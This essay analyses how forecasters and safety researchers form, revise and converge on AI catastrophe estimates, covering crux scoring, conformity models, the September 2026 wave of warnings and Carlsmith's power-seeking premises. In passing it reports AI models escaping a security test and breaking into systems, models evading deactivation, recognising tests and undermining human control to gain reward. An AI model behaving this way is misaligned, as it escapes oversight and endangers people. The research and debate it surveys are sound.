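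Changing the question narrowed the gap far more than eight weeks of debate did. When Rosenberg's team asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, a difference of 0.4 in log-odds. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

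### How to score a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would shift their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. A good crux has to matter to the estimate, and it must have a real chance of going either way. The project's score combines both. If U is an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C is the event in the crux, a person's uncertainty about something with probability p is

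H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. The crux is worth the amount of uncertainty about U that it should remove on average:

value = H(P(U)) − [ P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C)) ]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would go up to 28% if that happened and down to 15.7% if it didn't. Her uncertainty would fall on average from 0.500 to 0.490, about 2% of the drop she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The best crux gave about 5% of the possible drop for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

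A separate score measures how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer to a crux. The highest-scoring crux was whether METR or a similar evaluation group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

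The example below shows why even the best crux does so little to bring estimates together. It involves a concerned person and a sceptic whose estimates are near their groups' final medians. The concerned person gives the event a 25% chance and the sceptic gives it 1%. These figures match their groups' medians, but the concerned person's reactions are invented.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
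|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 5.5 |
| If the event happens | 32% | 1% | 31 | 3.8 |
| If it doesn't | 16% | 0.09% | 15.9 | 5.3 |

If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the concerned person's rises from 20% to 32%, so the gap in percentage points widens. If it doesn't happen, the concerned person's estimate falls by only 4 points, to 16%. He also can't expect his estimate to fall on average, because he gives the event a 25% chance, and 0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 20%. The sceptic is even more constrained. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, the average of her future estimates would be above 0.1%, and she should raise her estimate today.

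So a small expected change doesn't show that someone is closed-minded. The crux also had to resolve by 2030, which leaves 70 years in which a catastrophe could still happen. Participants considered the cruxes one at a time, so nobody knows how far they would move if several surprises happened at once.

### News about one's own side

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people who shared its view would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates had halved. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. The table gives each group's median estimate of catastrophe if the change of mind happens and if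 it doesn't.

| Change of mind by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 32% |

This could be a sign of conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish normative influence, in which people defer to their social or intellectual peers, from informational influence, in which they infer that people whose reasoning they trust must have come across surprising new evidence. They think informational influence is more likely, but they can't tell the two apart with their data.

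The numbers give some support to the informational explanation. The alignment researchers would only need to halve their estimates, but the concerned group's median would fall by 70% or more. Someone who just wanted to follow those researchers would only halve their own estimate. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so anything that convinced the median superforecaster would probably have convinced several of them directly. The sceptics could have been predicting their own reaction to the evidence rather than to their peers.

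The sceptics' indifference to the alignment researchers is weak evidence of tribalism. The sceptics were asked how they would react if worried people became less worried, and someone already at 0.1% can lower their estimate very little. The concerned group did respond to superforecasters, though less than to its own experts. A fairer comparison would come from asking each group how it would react if people from either side changed their minds in the same way, in a direction that leaves the group room to move its own estimate.

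### Whether either side had earned deference

A good track record would be a reason to defer to the other side. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on them. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Across all participants, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of each of the long-term risks.

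On the AI questions, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, though both groups underestimated progress. Across four benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

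Superforecasters therefore have a reason to defer somewhat to experts on the speed of AI progress. But all four questions depend on that speed, so together they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would. They also provide little evidence about whether powerful AI will kill people. The sceptics in the collaboration already expected such AI by 2100, and had other reasons for their low estimates, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

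The failure to converge looks more reasonable because forecasters' accuracy was not linked to their risk estimates. If the most accurate forecasters had all given high estimates, the sceptics would have had to explain why they ignored them. As it is, neither side can cite its overall record as a reason for the other to give way. Both sides may still be overconfident, since under Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners would agree even without a record to settle the matter.

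### An audience that did move

The Harvard event of March 2026 had a very different result. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, reports that by the end the audience's median estimate had risen by one band, to 60–80%, and its mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

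| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates did not correlate significantly with how much they knew about the arguments. Afterwards, the people who had known least gave higher estimates, so an hour of shared discussion had created a difference between groups that started out alike. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so the drop in the bottom row may be chance, but people who already knew the arguments clearly responded less.

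This self-selected audience may have felt pressure to report more worry after listening to an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they had really changed their minds. Greater confidence doesn't rule out social influence, since the students in Lorenz's experiment also grew more confident after seeing each other's guesses.

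For AI safety researchers, the audience's familiarity with the arguments matters more than the size of the average shift, because people seem to change their estimates most when the arguments are new to them. If researchers pick up their estimates from those around them, they probably do so in their first months in the field, and an experiment on people who have argued about AI for years would show no change.

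### Opponents and allies

The results of the tournament and the collaboration can be read as evidence that participants resisted social pressure. The sceptics are the better example, because they put in more hours, read the other side's essays and questioned its experts, yet their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. It would have risen further if they tended to adopt the views of the people around them.

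Another reading is that they were loyal to their own side. The organisers put people into two opposing groups, and moderators sometimes had to step in when the discussion became combative. One sceptic complained that the other team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". The groups in the earlier tournament also differed socially, since 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If people held out against opponents to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues, they were conforming to their own group.

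Different starting assumptions could also explain why estimates stay apart, without any social pressure. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces the disagreement over existential risk to different premises about cause and effect. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. A few calls are unlikely to change these outlooks, whether people formed them alone or adopted them from friends.

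A simple model shows why the failure to converge can't decide between these readings. Suppose that discussion moves each person a fraction α of the way towards the average of their own camp, and a fraction β of the way towards the average of the other:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + α(own camp's average − xᵢ) + β(other camp's average − xᵢ)

If we average this over each camp, the pull towards allies cancels out, so the gap between the camps is multiplied by 1 − 2β. The spread within each camp is multiplied by 1 − α − β. In the collaboration, the gap between the medians shrank to 92% of its original size in log-odds, so β was about 0.04. But α could have been zero, or it could have been 0.5, in which case everyone would have moved halfway towards their allies and the spread within each camp would have more than halved. The gap would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone how far people moved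 towards their allies.

The ranges within the groups give a rough idea of α. In log-odds, the concerned group's range was 3.8 at the start and 3.9 at the end, so its members showed no sign of converging. The sceptics' range shrank from 17 to 10, but that depends on whether the lowest estimate is one in a billion or one in a million, and one sceptic's first answer was a typing error. Each range depends on just two people's estimates. The concerned participants may also have influenced each other as much as they ever would before the project began, in which case no further effect would appear during its eight weeks.

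A proper test within one camp would therefore need a question that its members have not yet discussed. Researchers from a single organisation or circle could first answer in private, and the experimenter could then assign them at random to one of four conditions:

- they see the answers of respected colleagues;
- they see the same answers, attributed to researchers from another camp;
- they see their colleagues' answers and learn that all of them relied on one memo, which they get to read;
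- they see nothing and simply answer again.

The experiment needs some participants who see no one else's estimates, because someone whose first answer happened to be unusually high will tend to give a lower one next time, which looks like movement towards the group. If people move more for colleagues than for outsiders, they trust their own side more, perhaps with good reason. Showing people the memo their colleagues relied on comes closer to testing for conformity in the strict sense. Once people have read the memo, the estimates of ten colleagues who relied on it add little evidence, so anyone who still moves as far as those who saw ten apparently separate judgments is giving the group too much weight.

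The 2022 tournament could provide an easier version of this test. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later met the other group. If estimates converged within these teams but stopped converging when the two groups met, α would be much larger than β. The difference would still include sensible learning from teammates, but the comparison would show whether people who resisted the other group's views had also resisted those of their own group.

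## Why many estimates moved at the same time

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". By the end of the next day, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano had both published probabilities of disaster, and it looked as though the experts had suddenly become alarmed. Researchers whose estimates move at the same time may have seen the same evidence, or they may be following each other. To tell which, we need to know what each person believed before, what they believe now and why they changed their mind. Few people publish all three.

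### The record of revisions

| When | Who | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to May 2022 | Joseph Carlsmith | about 5% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 | above 10% | the old figure implied too little worry about very capable AI |
| 2020 to August 2022 | Ajeya Cotra | 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, median 2050 | 35% by 2036, median 2040 | a lower bar for such AI, easier training, fast progress |
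| 2022 to October 2023 | AI researchers in general | AI that beats humans at every task by 2060, median risk 5% | by 2047, median risk 5% | none recorded |
| April to May 2023 | 11 forecasters worried about AI | median risk 25% by 2100 | 20% | three of the six who went down cited public and government attention after GPT-4 |
| September to November 2026 | Paul Christiano | 4% risk of losing control within a year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover within a year | hundreds of mathematical results by AI, and a finding by METR |

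Carlsmith's revision is the best documented. In April 2021, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave about 5% and called the figure "highly-unstable". A note from May 2022 put it above 10%. In an essay a year later, Carlsmith explained that the 5% had clashed with another of his own numbers, a 65% chance that sufficiently capable AI would exist by 2070:

risk by 2070 = P(such AI by 2070) × P(catastrophe if it exists)

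5% = 65% × 7.7%

Even if he had become certain that such AI was coming, his estimate would have risen only to 7.7%, so faster progress alone can't have taken him above 10%. He also had to raise the second factor, and he did so after imagining how he would feel when facing billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be "more than 8% scared". He noticed the problem fairly soon after releasing the report, and the note appeared six months before ChatGPT. In his account, he was checking his numbers against each other, and no product launch or famous person's statement prompted him to do it, though he may not know everything that influenced him.

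In April 2022, a month before Carlsmith's note, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He meant the pessimism seriously, although the title was an April Fools' joke. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises it as mainly claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy. Yudkowsky was stating an old belief more bluntly. MIRI had already announced in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed".

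The post still gave readers a prominent opinion to react to. One commenter deferred to MIRI, perhaps sensibly, adopting its scenario because its reasoning had seemed very good whenever they could examine it. Another disagreed with Yudkowsky's view but found it useful to know, and put the chance of success at about 30%.

In August 2022, Cotra reported in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she now expected transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) about ten years sooner than she had in 2020. Her reasons were mostly technical. She also noted that very short timelines had become much more common on the forum LessWrong and in parts of the machine learning community, but didn't say that this had influenced her. She said her earlier probabilities had bounced around, so that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on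 different days.

Three prominent announcements came within five months of each other, but the beliefs behind them changed at different times. MIRI's pessimism dates from 2020 or earlier, Carlsmith's doubts began in 2021, and Cotra's view shifted over two years.

Geoffrey Hinton's published figures suggest changes of mind that may not have happened. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that the risk was above 50%. In August 2026 he told CNN 10–20%, according to Axios. The higher number is his independent impression and the lower one allows for other people's opinions, so he may have held both throughout, despite the big apparent drop after 2024. Yoshua Bengio's 20%, from 2023, is a single figure and can't show a change. A few months after GPT-4 came out, both men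 signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their signatures show only that they were concerned, not how much their estimates had moved.

Some of the evidence has also pointed to higher risk, and some to lower risk. MIRI (2024) announced that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development.

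### Changed dates and changed risk

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues found that the expected arrival of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier on the question about tasks and 48 years earlier on the question about occupations. Researchers also expected 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones sooner. But their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell.

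This is less odd than it sounds, because that question had no deadline. If someone is confident that human-level AI will arrive eventually, learning that it will arrive sooner should change their estimate of the total risk only if there will be less time to prepare or the faster route is more dangerous. New dates matter much more when the question has a deadline. For example, switching from Cotra's old dates to her new ones would change someone's estimate of the risk by that deadline, even if they always thought transformative AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived.

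| Catastrophe by | With the old dates | With the new dates | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 3% | 7% | 0.9 |
| 2050 | 10% | 12% | 0.2 |
| Any time, if such AI is certain to come | 20% | 20% | 0 |

This person's estimate for 2036 has more than doubled, even though they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous AI is. A reader who saw only the estimate would think the person had become much more worried.

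The September 2026 estimates covered periods of one, three and ten years, so they would change considerably if researchers changed their minds about when more capable AI will arrive. Researchers often revise those dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, explains what a single model release implied about the timing. If many researchers interpret the same release in the same way, their short-term risk estimates will move together even if they never discuss risk with each other.

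### What common evidence does to the spread

Shared evidence and a shared role model should leave different traces. If everyone sees evidence of the same strength s, everyone moves by the same distance in log-odds:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + s

If everyone moves a fraction λ of the way towards a prominent person's figure L, those who start further away move more:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + λ(L − xᵢ)

The first rule leaves the spread unchanged. The second multiplies it by 1 − λ, so moving halfway towards a prominent figure halves it.

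| Before | After evidence that doubles the odds | After moving halfway to a leader's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 14% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Range in log-odds: 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The person at 50% goes down if people are moving towards the leader's number, and up under the other rule. So if people who were already more worried than the leader become even more worried, they aren't moving towards the leader's number.

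Only the 2023 adversarial collaboration has numbers from safety researchers that allow even a rough version of this test. In the concerned group, the highest estimate fell from 65% to 55% and the lowest from 4% to 2.4%, which are drops of 0.4 and 0.5 in log-odds. If the group had been moving towards the sceptics' median of 0.1%, the highest estimate should have fallen about twice as far as the lowest, because it started about twice as far away. The nearly equal drops fit a response to shared evidence better, as does the reason given by half of those who lowered their estimates. But these figures cover only the highest and lowest estimates in a group of 11, and five members didn't change their estimates at all.

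Even with better data, noise is one of several things that could distort the test, because unusually high or low answers tend not to recur. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance, people will seem to have moved a fifth of the way towards the average even if no one's view has changed. Comparing the spread of answers before and after avoids this, since new noise replaces the old.

People can also copy the change in a colleague's estimate instead of the estimate itself. A researcher who hears that a respected colleague has doubled their odds may double their own, whatever they were before. If everyone does this, the spread stays the same, as it would if everyone had doubled their odds after examining the evidence for themselves. An unchanged spread is therefore good evidence that people aren't moving towards one figure, but it doesn't show that they are thinking independently.

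Evidence that everyone sees can also narrow the spread of estimates, if people had disagreed about whether to expect it. In 2025, experts on a large forecasting panel estimated the probability that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open problems, by 2040. The top quarter gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Suppose two people, one at 81% and one at 30%, both thought the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if AI got that good at mathematics and 5% if it didn't. Their overall estimates of the risk would have been about 17% and 10% before the announcement, and both would rise to 20% if it convinced them that AI had become that good.

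overall risk for the first person: 0.81 × 20% + 0.19 × 5% ≈ 17%

overall risk for the second person: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 5% ≈ 9.5%

After the announcement both say 20%, though neither has paid any attention to the other. An observer could tell that they came to agree independently only by knowing what each had predicted about mathematics, which is a good reason to ask people about nearer events as well as the risk itself.

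### Shifts that people could have foreseen

A rise in worry after a new model might mean that the model was surprising, or that people had failed to use what they already knew. Carlsmith's essay is about telling these apart. It builds on the rule that limited the sceptic in the crux example: your current probability should equal the average of those you expect to hold later. If you have a chance q of someday reaching x times your current probability p, then p must be at least q × xp, and so

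q ≤ 1/x

A forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. People with extreme estimates should therefore think it very unlikely that they will ever move even to somewhat less extreme ones. David Thorstad, whose estimate is 0.00002%, should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever finding evidence that would justify 0.2%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

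By this rule, Carlsmith's own increase had at most an even chance of happening, so it is little cause for embarrassment. A longer series of increases would be more embarrassing. If a group's estimate doubled three times, from 5% to 40%, its members should have given that at most a one-in-eight chance at the start. Still, Carlsmith doesn't think people should hold their new estimates down to look consistent. He wondered whether he had received enough new evidence to justify doubling his estimate, and decided that his earlier estimate might have been wrong.

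The direction of a change in an estimate can sometimes be predictable, though people often think it never should be. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which you are drifting down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, there's a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile on, you expect to pass a sign if there is no waterfall. There's an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see one and your estimate will fall to zero. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 8%.

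Many researchers may be in this position, expecting advanced AI but unable to learn how dangerous it is until it is close. Their estimates should then rise together as the years pass without a slowdown, even if nobody copies anyone else or is surprised. But the rise should be small, as in the example. If someone's estimate jumped from 8% to 50% when they saw no sign of a slowdown, either their earlier numbers were wrong or they had learned something else.

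A reader who commented on the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* argues that predictable changes can be rational even when they look like repeated mistakes. Economists have found that the interest rate forecasts implied by financial markets often miss in the same direction for years. This can happen when people are learning about a slow-moving trend, because each new observation corrects only part of the original error. If safety researchers all started with the same mistaken idea of how fast AI would improve, they would repeatedly revise their estimates in the same direction without conforming to anyone.

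Carlsmith thinks the main obstacles to changing one's mind quickly are social, such as embarrassment, status and loyalty to a tribe. If he is right, a prominent person's statement could prompt others to make changes they had been putting off. He also imagines a sceptic who plans to keep their estimate below 1% until the experts start to worry. This deference is reasonable, but the sceptic should already have considered how likely the experts were to start worrying. If that was quite likely, the sceptic's estimate should have been higher from the beginning.

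The same reasoning can help identify conformity after a leader speaks. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade startled the public, but it shouldn't have surprised safety researchers much. Seven months earlier, the median estimate at the February summit was 25%, though for a broader event and a longer period. If a researcher already knew what such colleagues thought but still raised their estimate after Hubinger spoke, they would be giving weight to old information because it had become prominent.

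### September 2026

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models escape a security test and break into the AI company Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns; Hubinger agrees with Coxon and gives over 10% within a decade; OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes solution |
| September 9 | Christiano joins OpenAI's board and gives 4% within one year and 15% within three |
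| October 6 | OpenAI releases hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers |
| October 16 | The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he has started to take extinction risk seriously |
| November 16 | Christiano gives a new, looser figure for the coming year |

Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in helped spur Coxon to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader. His reasons for holding his beliefs are less clear, since someone can hold a belief for years before an incident prompts them to announce it.

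Hubinger probably held this estimate before the resignation too. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who heads an alignment team, replied on the day of the resignation, which left very little time to form a new view of extinction, and reports of the reply describe no change of mind. Coxon seems to have affected when Hubinger published the number, but not the number itself. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considered the current risk low, and presents the 10% as the danger "without proper safeguards". Hall mentions no such condition. If Hubinger did attach it, the unconditional estimate may have been lower than 10%.

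In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote "I now believe" that there is a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. His reasons, which others can check, were that AI may soon automate AI research and that recent incidents suggest training AI agents to collect as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control. He had been concerned about AI for years, and Chivers notes that he co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016. The change was in how soon he expected the danger. His statement came a day after Coxon's but didn't mention him, and people seldom join a company's board at a day's notice, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

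Two months later he seemed more worried still. In an interview published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of AI takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If his estimate went from 4% to 10%, the odds rose by a factor of 2.7. But his estimate may not have changed at all, because 4% may already count as "more like 10% than 1%". It is closer to 1% in percentage points, where the midpoint is 5.5%, but closer to 10% in log-odds, where the midpoint is 3.2%. However, he told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow, and Constantin reports that hundreds of AI results in mathematics within about a month had changed his view. It's more likely than not that his estimate rose, but nobody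 can say by how much.

Others described changing their minds without giving numbers. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in AI recalls expecting language models to mature into a bounded, safe technology, as earlier kinds of AI had. The researcher no longer thinks the models' present weaknesses limit the danger much, and worries that the models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. The researcher argues from evidence and presents the argument as missing from the public debate, so the researcher can't simply be repeating what others were saying.

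Gowers (2026), who isn't a safety researcher, is unusually open about how other people influenced his thinking. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he recalls that he used to worry more about climate change. Then a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new AI safety institute, and another gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours. He writes that it's hard to separate "what I have read from what I have come up with". Other people got him to look at the question, but he went through the arguments and stayed far too uncertain to defend a particular position. Social influence on what people pay attention to is different from conformity in what they conclude, though it can lead to conformity if everyone reads the same book.

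News coverage made the shift look bigger by mixing old estimates with new ones. On September 9, Axios listed estimates from Hinton, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk in an article prompted by the Anthropic warnings. Hinton had given his in August, and Amodei's 10–25% was from 2023. A reader could easily have thought that half a dozen insiders had become alarmed in the same week.

Counting these estimates as separate warnings would be a serious mistake even if all of them had been new. Suppose the July break-ins justify doubling the odds, which raises a researcher's estimate from 10% to 18%. Four colleagues then announce that they have doubled their odds because of the same break-ins. If the researcher doubles again for each colleague, the odds rise 32-fold in total and the estimate reaches 78%, all from one piece of evidence. Counting the same evidence repeatedly can start information cascades and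 panics.

Timing can't show who was following whom, because too much happened at once. Klainerman points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and Coxon's warning came on the same day. If a researcher's estimate was higher on September 10 than on September 7, either could have caused the increase. People also drew different lessons from the same events. Hall writes that Coxon and Hubinger saw the break-ins as early signs of a catastrophe, while some security experts saw a faster version of a familiar problem. Klainerman reviewed the mathematical results and remained sceptical that AI could keep improving itself without human help.

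The public reaction might have lowered some estimates. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days and that politicians began to discuss aggressive oversight. Three of the six forecasters who became less worried in 2023 cited attention of this kind as a reason. Anyone who reasoned the same way should have become a little less worried in September 2026, but a researcher whose estimate fell from 30% to 25% is unlikely to announce it during a week of warnings.

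### What a panel could settle

A panel of people who answer the same question every few months would include those whose estimates stayed the same or fell. The closest example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the forecasts about Millennium Prize Problems. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025, with over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, and plans to run it until 2028. But the questions in its first three rounds were about AI's progress and its effects on science, work and society, not the probability of a catastrophe. The organisers said later rounds would include some questions about risk. The panel also includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so it would need enough safety researchers to analyse separately.

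The surveys of AI researchers put the same questions to a new set of people each time. Safety leaders at the February 2026 summit answered questions about risk only once. Nobody seems to have recorded the same safety researchers' estimates before and after September 8, so we don't know whether the typical safety researcher's estimate rose that month. The public statements can't show this either, because they come almost entirely from worried people.

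A panel would still have to separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of the mathematical news, which would be easier because some people learned of one before the other. OpenAI's mathematics team must have known about the Navier–Stokes solution before the announcement, and Coxon's close colleagues may have known his opinions for months. If OpenAI staff had raised their estimates before September 8 and outsiders only afterwards, the solution would be the more likely cause. If people who had never met Coxon changed their estimates a lot while his colleagues hardly changed theirs, the strangers probably learned something new from his warning. If colleagues who had heard all his arguments in private changed their estimates only after he became famous, that would be much better evidence of conformity than any sequence of public statements.

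## Assumptions shared by high and low estimates

Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% may still agree that the question has a useful numerical answer. They may also agree on what would count as the catastrophe and which chain of events would lead to it. We can't see this agreement from the gap between their numbers, so we need estimates with step-by-step reasoning. The best collection of these is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI and the reviews of it.

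### Carlsmith's premises and his reviewers

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. More power helps with almost any goal, so a system with flawed goals would have a reason to take power from humans. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The table gives his original probabilities beside those of two reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

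| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
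| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.00002% | 44% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. With low and high values for each premise, his product ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. (He later raised it to above 10%.)

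Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outsiders to review his report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews and a summary of each reviewer's probabilities and objections.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | A main point of difference from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | above 77% | expects society to respond badly to warnings |
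| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | expects such AI around 2030, perhaps without useful warnings |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | thinks some routes to catastrophe fall outside the premises |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | wants more on the balance between aligned and misaligned AI |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | wants more on the biases of people deploying AI |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | somewhat more hopeful about avoiding large failures |
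| David Wallace | 2% | expects such AI later |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | expects early accidents to prompt corrections |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | thinks correcting failures will be fairly easy |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | doubts that AI will seek power by default |
| Anonymous computer scientist | below 0.001% | thinks the framing neglects links with human misuse |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | doubts that disempowerment would be permanent |

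Ten of the twelve gave a probability for every one of Carlsmith's premises, and the other two gave all but one, yet the highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. For eight of the ten, the product of these probabilities is within about a percentage point of the stated total.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo give nearly the same probability that someone will be able to build such systems, and exactly the same probability that losing control to them would be an existential catastrophe. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from the third and fifth premises. If they agreed on those, the products of their probabilities would differ by a factor of 14 instead of about two million.

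Open Philanthropy sent the reviewers the breakdown they all used, so their sharing it isn't evidence that they conform. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire that Garfinkel filled in, asks for rough probabilities and explains that even these are better than words like "plausible". It also asks whether the project's framing makes sense, which gave reviewers a chance to object. But a breakdown can spread well beyond the people who receive a questionnaire. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises and describes the two sets as closely related. Someone who learned the subject from this review and Carlsmith's report would have read two assessments of the evidence that divide up the problem in largely the same way.

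### Objections to the breakdown

Some reviewers who used the form also criticised it. Garfinkel found it hard to put a probability on the central claim because he couldn't picture a disempowered humanity. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, for example, computer emulations of human brains run the economy, and Garfinkel could see a case for and against counting that as disempowerment. Lifland wanted to start from what it would take to reach safety rather than what it would take to fail. The anonymous engineer wanted a simpler, less precise argument.

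Garfinkel also questioned the common picture of dangerous AI as a single system with its own objectives, since networks of people and machines carry out large tasks such as building a space station. If future AI works that way, the danger may come from how the parts interact, and he thought a decent share of current alignment research wasn't obviously relevant to that. Carlsmith was also unsure, and remarked that Google is in some sense an agent but doesn't behave like a very large human. If Garfinkel's worry is right, Kokotajlo (65%) and Thorstad (0.00002%) both estimated the probability of the wrong event.

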